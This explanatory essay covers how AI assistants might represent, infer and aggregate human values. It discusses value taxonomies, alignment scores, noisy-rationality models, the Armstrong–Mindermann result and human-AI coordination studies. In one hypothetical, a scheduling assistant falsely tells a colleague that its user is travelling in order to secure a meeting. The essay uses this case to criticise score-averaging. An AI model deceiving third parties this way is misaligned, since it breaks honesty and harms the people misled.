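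Each taxonomy also belongs to a person or a group. The notation distinguishes the values Joan holds from the values her assistant believes she holds, and the software has access only to the latter.

The last piece is alignment, the degree to which behaviour promotes the values in a taxonomy. For each property, the software multiplies its importance by how far the behaviour satisfies it, adds up the results and divides by the number of properties:

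alignment = sum of (importance × satisfaction) / number of properties

### Fairness in a mutual-aid app

Osman and d'Inverno apply the model to uHelp, an app from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona. People use it to find help among those they know, such as someone to cover a shift or lend chairs for a party.

The first community was a group of single parents. For them, fairness meant balanced give and take, because they wanted to stop members from constantly asking for help and never offering any. A second community consisted of volunteers who helped older people. The same rule went against this community's values, because the older people were supposed to feel free to ask for help without giving anything back. Fairness there meant that the volunteers should have equal workloads.

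The taxonomy includes both readings. Under "fairness", one branch runs through "reciprocity" to "balanced give and take", which has two properties. The first, p1, compares a member's requests with their offers of help. The second, p2, compares requests with how often others chose the member to help. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that a community might need both, because under p2 alone someone who always volunteers but never gets chosen would lose the right to ask for help. The other branch runs through "fair treatment" to "balanced division of labour" and a property p3, which holds when tasks are spread evenly enough among volunteers. The taxonomy also has a node for fitting reward, which nobody has yet grounded.

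The volunteers' group gives p1 and p2 an importance of 0 and p3 an importance of 0.9. In the example, the single parents see the new branch, like it, and settle on 0.8 for p1, 0 for p2 and 0.7 for p3.

Satisfaction of p3 falls as the workloads become less equal. Suppose two volunteers do 60% and 40% of the tasks. Making their shares equal would mean moving 10% of the work, and the community has set the limit at 20%. Satisfaction is then 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. It would be 1 if the shares were already equal, and negative if more than 20% of the work had to move.

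For the final calculation, Osman and d'Inverno use new weights, 1 for p1 and 0.5 for p3. They suppose a community whose incentives to volunteer work only moderately well, so p1 has a satisfaction of 0.5, and whose rules spread the tasks evenly, so p3 has 0.9. Alignment with fairness is

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

They call this a weighted average, but an ordinary weighted average would divide by the total weight, 1.5, rather than by two, and would give 0.63. With division by two, a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75.

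The result also depends on whether p2 is counted. Its weight is zero, so it adds nothing to the numerator, but by the formal definition it remains in the taxonomy and should count as a third property. The score would then be 0.95 / 3, or about 0.32. Getting 0.475 requires removing p2 first, and the paper presents such pruning as an optional step for making the diagram easier to read. This doesn't affect comparisons of two policies within one community, since the divisor is the same for both, but it would make comparisons between two communities misleading.

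### A fairness score that rewards taking

A more serious problem is that the formula for p1 contradicts its stated meaning, which is that members should not ask for more help than they offer. Under the formula, p1 holds when requests divided by offers is greater than 1, which is true of members who ask for more than they offer. The satisfaction score also rises with the ratio of requests to offers, R. It is R − 1 when R is 1 or less, and (R − 1) / (maximum R − 1) when R is greater than 1.

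The table shows scores for three invented members, with the maximum ratio set at 10. It compares the printed formula, the same formula with the ratio inverted, and a simpler alternative that divides offers by requests and caps the result at 1.

| Member | Requests | Offers | As printed | Ratio turned over | Capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 10 | 2 | 0.44 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| Pau | 2 | 10 | −0.80 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
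| Laia | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the printed version, Marta ranks as the fairest of the three, even though she is exactly the kind of member the single parents were worried about. Pau ranks last, although he offers five times as often as he asks.

The mistake could change the sign of a whole community's alignment score. With the same maximum of 10, the satisfaction of 0.5 in the worked example corresponds to 5.5 requests for every offer. Inverting the ratio lowers that satisfaction to −0.82 and the alignment score from 0.475 to about −0.18.

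The same formula appears in the 2024 conference paper, the longer paper from that year, and the revision that Osman and d'Inverno posted in February 2026, so it is not a misprint in one copy. All three versions also contain a definition that gives the example the right way round, with offers outnumbering requests. The formula is only an illustration, and the app may never have used it. It also doesn't affect the general model, which works with whatever properties a developer supplies.

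Still, it shows how easily an ordinary software error can enter when a value is turned into a formula. The value was right, the community had discussed it, and the later arithmetic was consistent. Osman and d'Inverno note that stakeholders agree on the concepts while engineers define the properties, so the people most likely to notice that Marta should not come first may never see the formula.

Inverting the ratio leaves two problems. Laia, whose give and take balance perfectly, still scores zero, and the formula divides by zero for a member who has never asked for anything. The capped version treats Laia and Pau as equally fair. Whether that is right depends on the community's values rather than on technical considerations. A community that wants strict balance might think Pau should ask for more help, while one that only wants to discourage taking would be happy with him. Developers could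 find out what members think by showing them a few cases like these three and asking who is being fair, then keep the answers as tests that any later formula has to pass.

### Do values fit on one scale?

Even a correct formula assumes that enough of one value can make up for a shortfall in another. Tzeng and Dignum point out that researchers have no agreed way to model values that conflict or are incommensurable (have no common measure).

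Suppose Joan can't say whether an afternoon with the children is better or worse than an hour of preparation for the review. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as ten more minutes of preparation, should make it the better option. If she still can't say which is better, they were not equal, and no pair of numbers can represent her view, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another.

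Osman and d'Inverno allow people to give a partial order instead of numbers, so Joan could leave that pair unranked. But they add that software can easily translate a partial order into numbers, and that translation would supply the comparison she declined to make. The reply works only if the software also leaves the pair unranked.

Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, show that conflicts between values can be identified without measuring the values on a common scale. In their account, an action in a given situation raises a value, lowers it or leaves it unchanged, and two values conflict when the action raises one and lowers the other. Suppose someone who values both frugality and quality has to choose between a flimsy plastic table for $100 and a sturdy wooden one for $200. Buying the plastic table raises frugality but lowers quality. If the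 wooden table is half price, buying it raises both. Joan's assistant could likewise look for a time that suits both the review and the children before weighing one against the other.

Sometimes no such option exists. Chhogyal and colleagues think that some pairs, such as a free market and a regulated economy, conflict whatever one does. Directions alone then aren't enough to decide between options, so someone has to choose. The objection therefore seems right about a single total score, but it doesn't undermine the taxonomy, since software can report how an option does on each property without giving a total. In a similar technique from value sensitive design, designers first discard any option to which even a few stakeholders strongly object, then look among the rest for those that many people like.

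### Do checkable properties leave out duties?

Outcomes, such as how many tasks each volunteer did, are the easiest thing for software to check. Osman and d'Inverno explain alignment in terms of outcomes, saying that one can evaluate an outcome and infer from it whether the behaviour was aligned. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that lying is wrong even when it leads to a good outcome.

They answer that a property can apply to an action as well as to its results. A developer could write "the assistant never lies" as a property in a logic with terms for what is forbidden or permitted. That is true, but taking the average then cancels much of the effect.

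Suppose Joan's assistant has three properties of equal importance: it tells no lies, it keeps her late afternoons free, and it arranges the meeting before Friday. Each scores 1 if satisfied and −1 if not. The assistant could get Tom to accept an earlier slot by falsely telling him that Joan is travelling on Tuesday afternoon. This plan scores (−1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.33. An honest plan that fails to arrange the meeting before Friday scores (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, which is also 0.33, so this measure rates lying to Tom as no worse than failing to arrange the meeting in time.

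Developers can avoid this by checking duties first and scoring only the plans that pass. Osman and d'Inverno's general model allows this, since averaging is only one of its ways of combining properties. Checking for lies is harder than checking for meetings after 16:30, however, because the software has to know whether Joan is actually travelling, not just read her calendar. A team short of time will probably write the property about meetings and put off the one about lies.

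### Should software follow the norms of a role instead?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than simply aim to satisfy people's preferences.

Relying on role standards has several advantages. A good human secretary can keep confidences and avoid deceiving callers without working out what the employer wants from life. Role standards also protect people whose values the software was not meant to serve. For example, Joan's partner does not want Tom to hear about the clinic, and a duty of discretion covers this even if Joan is careless about it. An assistant that follows such standards may also need to collect less information about Joan.

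The argument is stronger against preferences than against values. The single parents' idea of fairness was already a shared standard for how members should treat one another, rather than a sum of what each member wanted. People also accept or reject role standards partly because of their values. The volunteers who helped older people, for example, rejected a rule about reciprocity because they considered it unfair. How a group turns its values into norms, and checks that the norms promote those values, is a separate subject.

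Role standards also leave many choices open. An assistant could book Tuesday at 17:00, ask Tom to settle for a half-hour call on Monday, or tell Joan that the meeting won't fit this week, and do each honestly, discreetly and within its authority. A conscientious secretary would choose based on what they knew about Joan. The assistant has to do the same, and it learns most of what it knows about her by watching what she does.

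## How software can reason about human behaviour

Behavioural reasoning means using what people do to infer why they do it and what they are likely to do next. When Joan accepts a late meeting, for example, her software assistant has to work out why she accepted and whether she would accept another one next week.

A theory in psychology has almost the same name but a different subject. Westaby's (2005) *Behavioral Reasoning Theory* aims to explain how people arrive at their actions. A person's beliefs and values influence their reasons, the specific factors they use to explain what they expect to do. Reasons for and against an action shape three broad motives: the person's attitude to the action, what they think people important to them expect, and how much control they think they have over the action. These motives shape intentions, which lead to behaviour. Westaby also expected reasons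 to affect intentions directly, because people like to be able to justify what they do. In one of Westaby's four studies, reasons helped predict both intentions and behaviour independently of the broad motives.

Software that watches Joan has to work backwards through this chain, from the act to the value. In an example from Westaby, an employee believes that staying at a company would bring meaningful work, respectable pay and excellent benefits, and values all of these, but leaves because their spouse needs to relocate. Someone who saw only the resignation might wrongly conclude that the employee cared little about the work. Asking for reasons would help, but Westaby expects reasons to grow stronger after the act, when people may use them to rationalise it. If Joan explains on Friday why she accepted Tuesday's meeting, some of her reasons may be ones she formed afterwards to justify accepting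 it.

### How well values predict behaviour

A person's general moral values only weakly predict their specific actions. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, looked at earlier studies that related the two. The significant correlations did not exceed 0.2 to 0.3, so values explained at best about 4 to 9% of the variation in behaviour. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 60% of people who score above the median on a value also score above the median on the behaviour, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The true correlations may be lower, because studies that find no relationship are less likely to be published.

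Attitudes predict behaviour somewhat better than values do. Kraus's *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* pooled 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between attitudes and later behaviour, which means attitudes accounted for about 14% of the variation. This fits Westaby's chain, in which attitudes are closer to the act than values are, but the figures for attitudes and values come from different kinds of study.

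Van den Berg and colleagues explain the weak relationship between values and behaviour by the number of steps between a value and an act. A person has to notice that the value is at stake, judge which action is right, form an intention and carry it out, and circumstances affect every step. In their example, a civil servant who generally puts fairness above loyalty would probably refuse to issue a friend's permit without due process, but wouldn't toss a coin to decide whether to save the friend or a stranger from drowning. Values tailored to the context predicted behaviour somewhat better, which is a reason to ground Joan's values separately in each setting.

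Some values also show up in behaviour more than others. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) found that stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviours that express them, while achievement and benevolence, the two values in conflict on Joan's Tuesday, related only marginally. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) found stronger relationships among people who gave a value high importance. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (Lake, Sneddon and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for behaviour one and two years later, in samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults. An assistant should therefore rely more on the values at the top of Joan's list than on those in the middle.

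A value can also matter to someone in general without being on their mind at a given moment. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, call the lasting priority a value trait and its importance during a particular activity a value state. To measure value states, they asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how important nine values had been to them while doing it. Joan's concern for her family is a value trait, but it may not be on her mind while she clears a backlog of invitations at ten to nine.

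These correlations mostly compare people with one another, and much of the evidence is self-reported. They do not show how well Joan's past behaviour predicts her future behaviour. An assistant with months of her calendar may predict it quite well, but to learn anything about her values from that record, it needs a model of how she chooses.

### Perfect choosers and noisy choosers

The simplest model assumes a perfectly rational person, who always picks the option with the highest utility, a number for how much they want it. Each choice then reveals a lot about what the person wants, but a single slip can make the inference wrong. If Joan taps "accept" by mistake, the assistant has to conclude that she wanted the meeting. If she declines an identical one the next day, the assistant can explain both answers only by supposing that she was exactly indifferent between accepting and declining.

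The noisily rational chooser, also called Boltzmann-rational, usually picks the better option but sometimes doesn't. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × utility), where exp is the exponential function:

P(option) = exp(β × its utility) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always picking the best option. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, the person picks it 55% of the time when β is 0.2, 73% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 5. In this model, mistakes that lose more utility are rarer, which is often plausible.

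Suppose the assistant suggests ten similar late-afternoon meetings, and Joan keeps seven and cancels three. With two options, the odds of keeping a meeting equal exp(β × gap), where the gap is the utility of keeping it minus the utility of cancelling it. The estimated gap is therefore ln(7/3) / β, or about 0.85 / β. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the assumption about Joan.

| Assumption about Joan | Implied utility gap |
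|---|---|
| She considers every meeting, with β = 1 | 0.85 |
| She considers every meeting, with β = 0.2 | 4.2 |
| She accepts five unread and considers the other five, with β = 1 | −0.41 |
| She accepts by habit and cancels only when something else comes up | Unknown, possibly 0 |

The gap is larger when β is small because someone who chooses very erratically would keep seven out of ten meetings only if she wanted them a lot. In the third row, the seven meetings she kept include all five that she didn't read. She kept two of the five she considered and cancelled three, so the gap is ln(2/3), which is negative because she would rather not have these meetings. Seven acceptances out of ten can mean that she strongly wants late meetings or that she slightly dislikes them, or they may not be evidence of her preference at all.

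The assistant can avoid part of the problem by comparing morning and afternoon meetings. If Joan keeps nine out of ten morning meetings, the gap for mornings is ln(9) / β, or about 2.2 / β. As long as β is the same at both times of day, the assistant can infer that she favours mornings more without knowing β. But if she is tired when she handles the afternoon requests, her β might be 1 for mornings and 0.2 for afternoons. The gaps would then be 2.2 for mornings and 4.2 for afternoons, which would mean she favours afternoons more.

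Ten answers are also too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% interval for the proportion she would keep in the long run goes from about 40% to 89%. Even if β were known to be 1, the corresponding interval for the gap would go from about −0.4 to 2.1.

### Habits and short-sighted plans

More data helps with random noise, but not with a mistake that Joan makes every time. Suppose she approves whatever is ninth in the queue each morning because by then she has stopped reading. The noisy model counts each approval as new evidence, so the assistant becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, acknowledge that noisy rationality explains some data on human behaviour better, but cite earlier work showing that systematic errors lead to incorrect inferences.

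Models of bounded choice are meant to represent particular limits on how people decide. One example is hyperbolic discounting, in which people undervalue later rewards, most sharply when the alternative is immediate. A common formula divides a reward by (1 + k × delay). Suppose an evening's rest is worth 6 to Joan on the evening itself, while an evening of preparation is worth 10 but benefits her only at the review two days later. Let k be 1 per day. A week ahead, rest is worth 6/8 = 0.75 to her and preparation 10/10 = 1, so she plans to prepare. When the evening comes, rest is worth 6 and preparation 10/3, or about 3.3, so she rests. Fitting a noisy model to these conflicting choices would lower the estimate of β. A model with discounting can explain both choices with one set of values, and the assistant can use it to predict the same reversal before the next review.

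Habit needs different treatment because a habitual act may not involve comparing options. A developer can estimate how likely an act is to have been habitual from signs such as how quickly Joan answered, and give the act less weight if it probably was. Speed was informative in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, but a quick answer can also mean that the decision was easy, so the developer would have to check with Joan whether her quick answers reflect habit.

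### Inferring goals and beliefs

Goal recognition is the task of inferring a person's goal from a few of their actions. Mirsky and colleagues describe several ways to do it. In inverse planning, the software looks for goals and constraints that would explain the actions. A related approach evaluates each candidate goal with an ordinary planning program, the kind that finds a good route to a goal.

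For example, Joan moves her gym session from Wednesday to Monday and then blocks out Wednesday afternoon. The assistant considers two possible goals, preparing for the review and having a lighter Thursday. It finds the shortest plan for each goal and counts how many of Joan's steps would be wasted. Neither step is wasted if she is preparing for the review, but both are if she wants a lighter Thursday. With β = 1 and each wasted step counted as 1, the noisy-choice formula gives weights of exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2) = 0.14. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she is preparing is now 1/1.14, or about 88%. The assistant would calculate the same probability if her real reason was a dentist's appointment, because that goal is not on its list.

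People also act on beliefs that may be false. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Software with a Bayesian theory of mind uses prior information to weigh the possible combinations of beliefs and desires. If that information shows that Ben hates anchovies, the software should assign a higher probability to a mistake.

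Similarly, Joan might accept Tuesday at 17:00 because she thinks the children will be at their grandparents'. If the family calendar shows that the visit has been cancelled, her acceptance is poor evidence that she puts the review first, and there is good reason to tell her about the cancellation before confirming the meeting.

De Font-Reaulx extends this reasoning to matters on which a person has never acted. We can infer that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom without ever seeing them run from one, because a scorpion threatens other things that people value. In De Font-Reaulx's proposal, the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value. Suppose Joan thinks a free hour on Wednesday would raise the chance of a good review from 0.6 to 0.8, and a good review is worth 10 to her and a bad one 0. The hour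 is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 2, even if she has never asked for a free hour. The calculation must use Joan's own probabilities, so if she is wrong about how much the hour would help, the assistant must decide whether to respect her estimate or correct it.

### When people model the agent

Joan may notice that the assistant treats her approvals as preferences, and decline a meeting she wouldn't mind so that it doesn't suggest more at that hour. An assistant that ignores this possibility will infer that she dislikes the meeting itself. Tom may also have noticed that Joan's assistant tends to split the difference between two proposals. If he wants to meet at 17:00 and she has proposed 16:00, he can ask for 18:00.

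Recursive models represent this kind of reasoning, in which one party's model of another includes the other's model of the first. Mirsky and colleagues mention interactive POMDPs, a mathematical framework in which an agent is uncertain about both the world and what the others believe. Such models can require a lot of computation, although approximations may reduce it. The problem is easier when the parties share a goal. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an agent pursue the same reward, but only the person knows it at first. The person's best plan then includes teaching the agent, so the agent can reasonably treat Joan's refusal as a lesson. It would be unsafe to assume a shared reward with Tom, whose interests only partly overlap with Joan's.

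### What behaviour alone cannot settle

All of these models start with some assumption about how people turn what they want into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that software cannot learn how people do this from behaviour alone, however much data it has.

One model describes a person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. Observers see only the policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π, so anything a person does is consistent with any set of values.

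The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that absurd explanations are among the simplest. Three of them would fit Joan's calendar perfectly:

- She wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment and is perfectly rational.
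- She wants the opposite of what she does and always picks the worst option for herself.

Moreover, any sensible account of Joan's behaviour has an opposite that is about as complex. If a planner p and a reward function R explain what she does, then so do a reward function with all the signs reversed and a planner that reverses every reward before acting on it. An assistant therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Joan loves her children or hates them and does the opposite of what she wants.

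The practical risk is large, and it can be measured by regret, the value someone loses because an agent did not follow the best policy. Without further assumptions, whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible for some reward function. Watching Joan for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly.

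Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. This part of their argument is weaker than the rest, since they support it only informally. The results about simplicity also require a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any explanation short. But the mirror image alone shows that a preference for simplicity will not recover someone's values.

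An obvious objection is that people infer each other's values all day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which desires are likely. Several kinds could help an assistant:

- People are roughly noisily rational, and the software adjusts this starting point to fit the errors it sees.
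- People have certain known biases, such as hyperbolic discounting.
- Some values are much more likely than others, so the assistant can start by assuming that parents care about their children.
- People's own statements about when they err are usually right. For example, Joan might tell the assistant to ignore anything she approves within two seconds.

None of these assumptions is certain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and other work in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. An assumption that suits Joan may be wrong for Tom. Developers therefore have to choose, and they should record their choice in the written human model, where users can see it and object. The proof is no reason to give up on inference, just as the possibility of an elaborate hoax is no reason to distrust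 every photograph. But a developer who claims to have learned a user's values purely from data has left out an assumption.

### Cooking with a partner

Much of the evidence on whether a model of human behaviour makes an agent a better partner comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish, and both receive the points.

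Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compared agents that had trained only with other agents against one that had trained with a model of people. They had reason to expect a difference, because an opponent's mistake usually helps an agent in a competitive game, while an agent that counts on a perfect partner in a cooperative game can do very badly. In their illustration, the agent goes left because it expects its partner to make the choice that earns them both 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

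To build the human model, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a program to predict a player's next move from the situation, then trained an agent to play well with that program. To test the agent, they recruited 60 people online, paired each with a single type of agent, and had everyone play in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than both an agent trained with copies of itself (p = .01) and one trained with a varied population of agents (p < .01).

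In one kitchen, the self-trained agent used only the top pot and waited there for its human partner, who had started filling the bottom one. In another, agents trained without the human model acted as if everyone would go round the kitchen in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow, depending on the situation.

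The human model was crude, and it was poor in the two kitchens where the agent had no advantage. A bad model can be worse than none. In simulations, a planning program that relied on a slightly wrong model of its partner got stuck in loops. The benefit was also smaller with real people than with simulated ones, perhaps because people learned the other agents' odd habits and did extra work to get around them, which made those agents look better.

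Carroll and colleagues also consider whether the human model helped merely by exposing the agent to more varied situations. They think this unlikely, since training with a varied population of agents did not help, but they don't rule it out. In a later study, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), researchers tested four agents with 25 people. Only the agent trained on a range of conventions (different ways of sharing the work) scored above the average for playing with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). With so few people and four agents, this is weak evidence of better-than-human play, but it suggests that preparing an agent for many possible partners can partly replace an accurate model of one.

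Training an agent with partners who use different strategies does not prepare it for people with different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. An agent that had trained with many partners, all trying to maximise the score, added onions to the player's tomato soup and made it worthless. The researchers concluded that training should include partners with different preferences, even preferences that lower the score. Similarly, an assistant trained only with people who maximise meetings would treat a gap in Joan's calendar at 17:00 as a space to fill.

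Researchers have since turned to agents that adapt to each partner during play. *CooT* (2025) has participants play one game with each of seven agents in each of three kitchens, after an unscored warm-up. Because everyone plays with every agent, a skilled player can't make one agent look better than another, which was possible when Carroll and colleagues gave each person only one. But people improve over the 21 games, so the order in which they meet the agents can affect the agents' scores.

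Results from a cooking game are good evidence that agents which do well with other agents can do badly with people. They are much weaker evidence about an assistant that has to work with Joan for years, because the game lasts a few minutes, has a clear score and involves only the players. Joan's aims change over time, and there is no score for how well the assistant helps her.

### Language models as models of people

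The human models in these experiments covered only one game. A language model is trained on large amounts of text about what people do and why, so it can guess at Joan's reasons without special training. Researchers have also trained language models directly on human choices. The best-known example is Centaur, released in 2024, an existing language model trained further on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than most of the specialised models that psychologists had built for those experiments. Critics replied that accurate prediction does not show that Centaur reaches its answers as people do, and that it could be exploiting patterns in the data.

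Joan's assistant may not need a model that resembles a mind, as long as the model predicts well in new situations. But if the model relies on patterns found only in laboratory tasks, its accuracy on those tasks is a poor guide to how well it will work with her calendar. The same caution applies to simulated participants, where researchers ask a language model to answer as a person of a given description would. A developer could use simulated users to find confusing wording before a trial. The developer would still need real people to find out how many wrong bookings users approve at the end of a long morning, at least until someone had shown that simulated users make careless mistakes in the same way.

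Evidence on theory of mind is also mixed. Mirsky and colleagues report that language models have succeeded on tests of it, but that results depend on how researchers word the task. Success on a test also doesn't show that a model can keep track of a person over a long interaction. It may give a plausible account of Joan's intentions on Monday and a different one on Tuesday without new evidence, or keep the same account when the evidence has changed. In a group, it also has to remember who believes what. For example, Tom may think Joan is free on Wednesday, while Joan knows that she isn't and her partner knows why.

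A language model could still supply the hypotheses for the inspectable record that Mirsky and colleagues propose. They would judge the result by whether it helps the agent anticipate people, ask useful questions and recover from misunderstandings, over time and with different partners. They also distinguish how confident an agent sounds from how well it can tell its correct judgements from its incorrect ones. If an assistant reports 90% confidence in its guesses about Joan's reasons, about nine in ten of those guesses should be right, and developers can check this by asking her about a sample of them.

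Armstrong and Mindermann's result assumes perfect prediction, so it would apply even to a language model that predicted Joan's every action. Such a model could forecast that she will approve the ninth request tomorrow morning, but someone would still have to supply an assumption to determine whether her approval reflects something she values or only that she has stopped reading.

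## Learning and combining what people value

Even with months of Joan's calendar, her assistant still has to find out which values to look for, how she ranks them, and what to do when Tom or her partner ranks them differently. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) calls this value inference and divides it into three steps. Identification finds the values that matter in a setting. Estimation works out each person's value system, meaning their values and the relative importance of each. Aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the group. Mistakes carry forward, because a value missed during identification can't be given any weight later.

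### Finding the values that matter

Schwartz intended his ten values to apply everywhere, which makes them awkward to use for a specific decision. People choosing an energy policy can probably say whether they care more about the landscape or energy independence, but they may struggle to choose between security and self-direction. Rankings also shift with the setting. In a preliminary study, *Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?* (2021), the same people ranked values differently for health apps than in general, and some chose completely different values.

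Axies is a method for listing the values that matter in a particular setting, based on what people have written about it. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) tried it on 59,461 opinions about relaxing COVID-19 measures and 3,221 about energy policy, from two Dutch public consultations. Participants chose among policies and could explain their choices. One wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again, saying that loneliness and isolation were killing more people than the virus.

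Three annotators first work separately. Software converts each of the 59,461 opinions into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then shows an annotator the opinion that differs most from those the group has already seen and from the values this annotator has already recorded. The annotator names the value behind each opinion, adds a few keywords, and stops when new opinions no longer change their list of values, so nobody has to read every opinion.

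The annotators then combine their lists. The software shows them the two most similar values first, and they decide whether to merge the pair, reword it or leave it unchanged. Finally, they check each entry against the standard features of a value and write down what holding that value would mean. One entry for COVID-19 was "mental health", with keywords such as loneliness and stress, and the goal of protecting and improving one's emotional and psychological well-being.

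Two groups of annotators each made a list of values for both consultations, and two policy experts and 52 crowd workers judged the lists. They were specific to their settings, understandable, and consistent between the groups. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) later compared the Axies values with Schwartz's, using 72 crowd workers. They found that the Axies values were more specific and better suited to labelling opinions. They also tested whether the Axies values were easier to understand, but don't claim that they were in their summary of the findings.

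The agreement between the groups is encouraging, but both worked from the same opinions, so both would miss the values of anyone who hadn't written one. Liscio and colleagues also acknowledge that a few annotators decide what goes on the list, while the people whose values are at stake take part only passively. Joan's office could similarly draw up a sensible list of values for scheduling meetings and still leave out her partner's wish to keep a clinic appointment private. Participants can also name values themselves, as they did in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), where some values were tied to research, such as scientific integrity, and others were personal commitments, such as sustainability and respect.

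### Values stated in conversations

People's conversations with AI systems may also show what they value. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic sampled 700,000 conversations with its Claude models from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that depended more on interpretation than on facts. They mainly wanted to count the values expressed in Claude's answers, and found 3,307 different ones. They also found 2,483 among users, but to protect privacy they counted only values that users had stated outright. For example, if someone choosing between a resort and a modest campground for a family reunion wrote that they wanted to strengthen family bonds, the researchers counted "family bonds" but did not infer a concern for relatives with less money.

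These counts don't measure users' value systems. The researchers did not rank any individual's values, and they found no stated human value in 54.9% of the conversations. The most common stated value, "authenticity", appeared in 3.8%, most often when people wanted marketing content, fiction or help with their careers. Someone who wants an advertisement to sound authentic may not care much about authenticity in life.

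The count also depended on the question the researchers asked. When they had Claude label the human values stated in the conversations, it found some in 45.1% of them. When they asked how Claude had responded to the user's values, it found values to respond to in 64.3%. Huang and colleagues accept that conversations alone cannot fully reveal underlying values. Their labels could still help with identification, for example by suggesting values that Joan could accept or reject.

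### Learning a ranking from comparisons and choices

Once there is a list of values, the software has to estimate what each value means in practice and how much each person cares about it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate tasks. The software first learns a grounding, here a function that scores how well a course of action serves each value. Then it learns the weights a particular person gives to those values.

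One example is a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability and has to choose between two routes. The routes' scores are negative because they represent the time and fuel used.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The motorway scores higher because it saves so much fuel, even though it is slower and the driver cares more about efficiency. But a weight means little without its scale, because changing the units can change the result. Measuring time in units half as long would double the efficiency scores, change the totals to −9.2 and −9.6, and make the city route score higher.

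The software learns the grounding through preference-based reinforcement learning, which uses comparisons between pairs of options. For each value, someone says how much better one route is than another, as a number from 0 to 1. This number should equal

exp(first score) / (exp(first score) + exp(second score))

The city route gets 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability when compared with the motorway. The formula is the same as for noisy choice with β = 1, but here it gives a degree of preference rather than a probability. The software adjusts its scores until they reproduce the answers. Since few people could give such exact numbers, the researchers suggest having them rate each route on a simple scale and calculating the numbers from the ratings.

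Asking people to compare options can reveal preferences that watching their choices does not. If a driver always takes route A, we learn that they prefer it to B and C, but not whether they prefer B to C.

The software learns the weights through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. It starts with a guess at the weights, calculates how often someone with those weights would take each action in each situation, and compares the result with how often the observed person does. It then changes the weights to reduce the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine values, so the method has to assume that people choose rationally and mainly by their values.

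### Simulated firefighters and drivers

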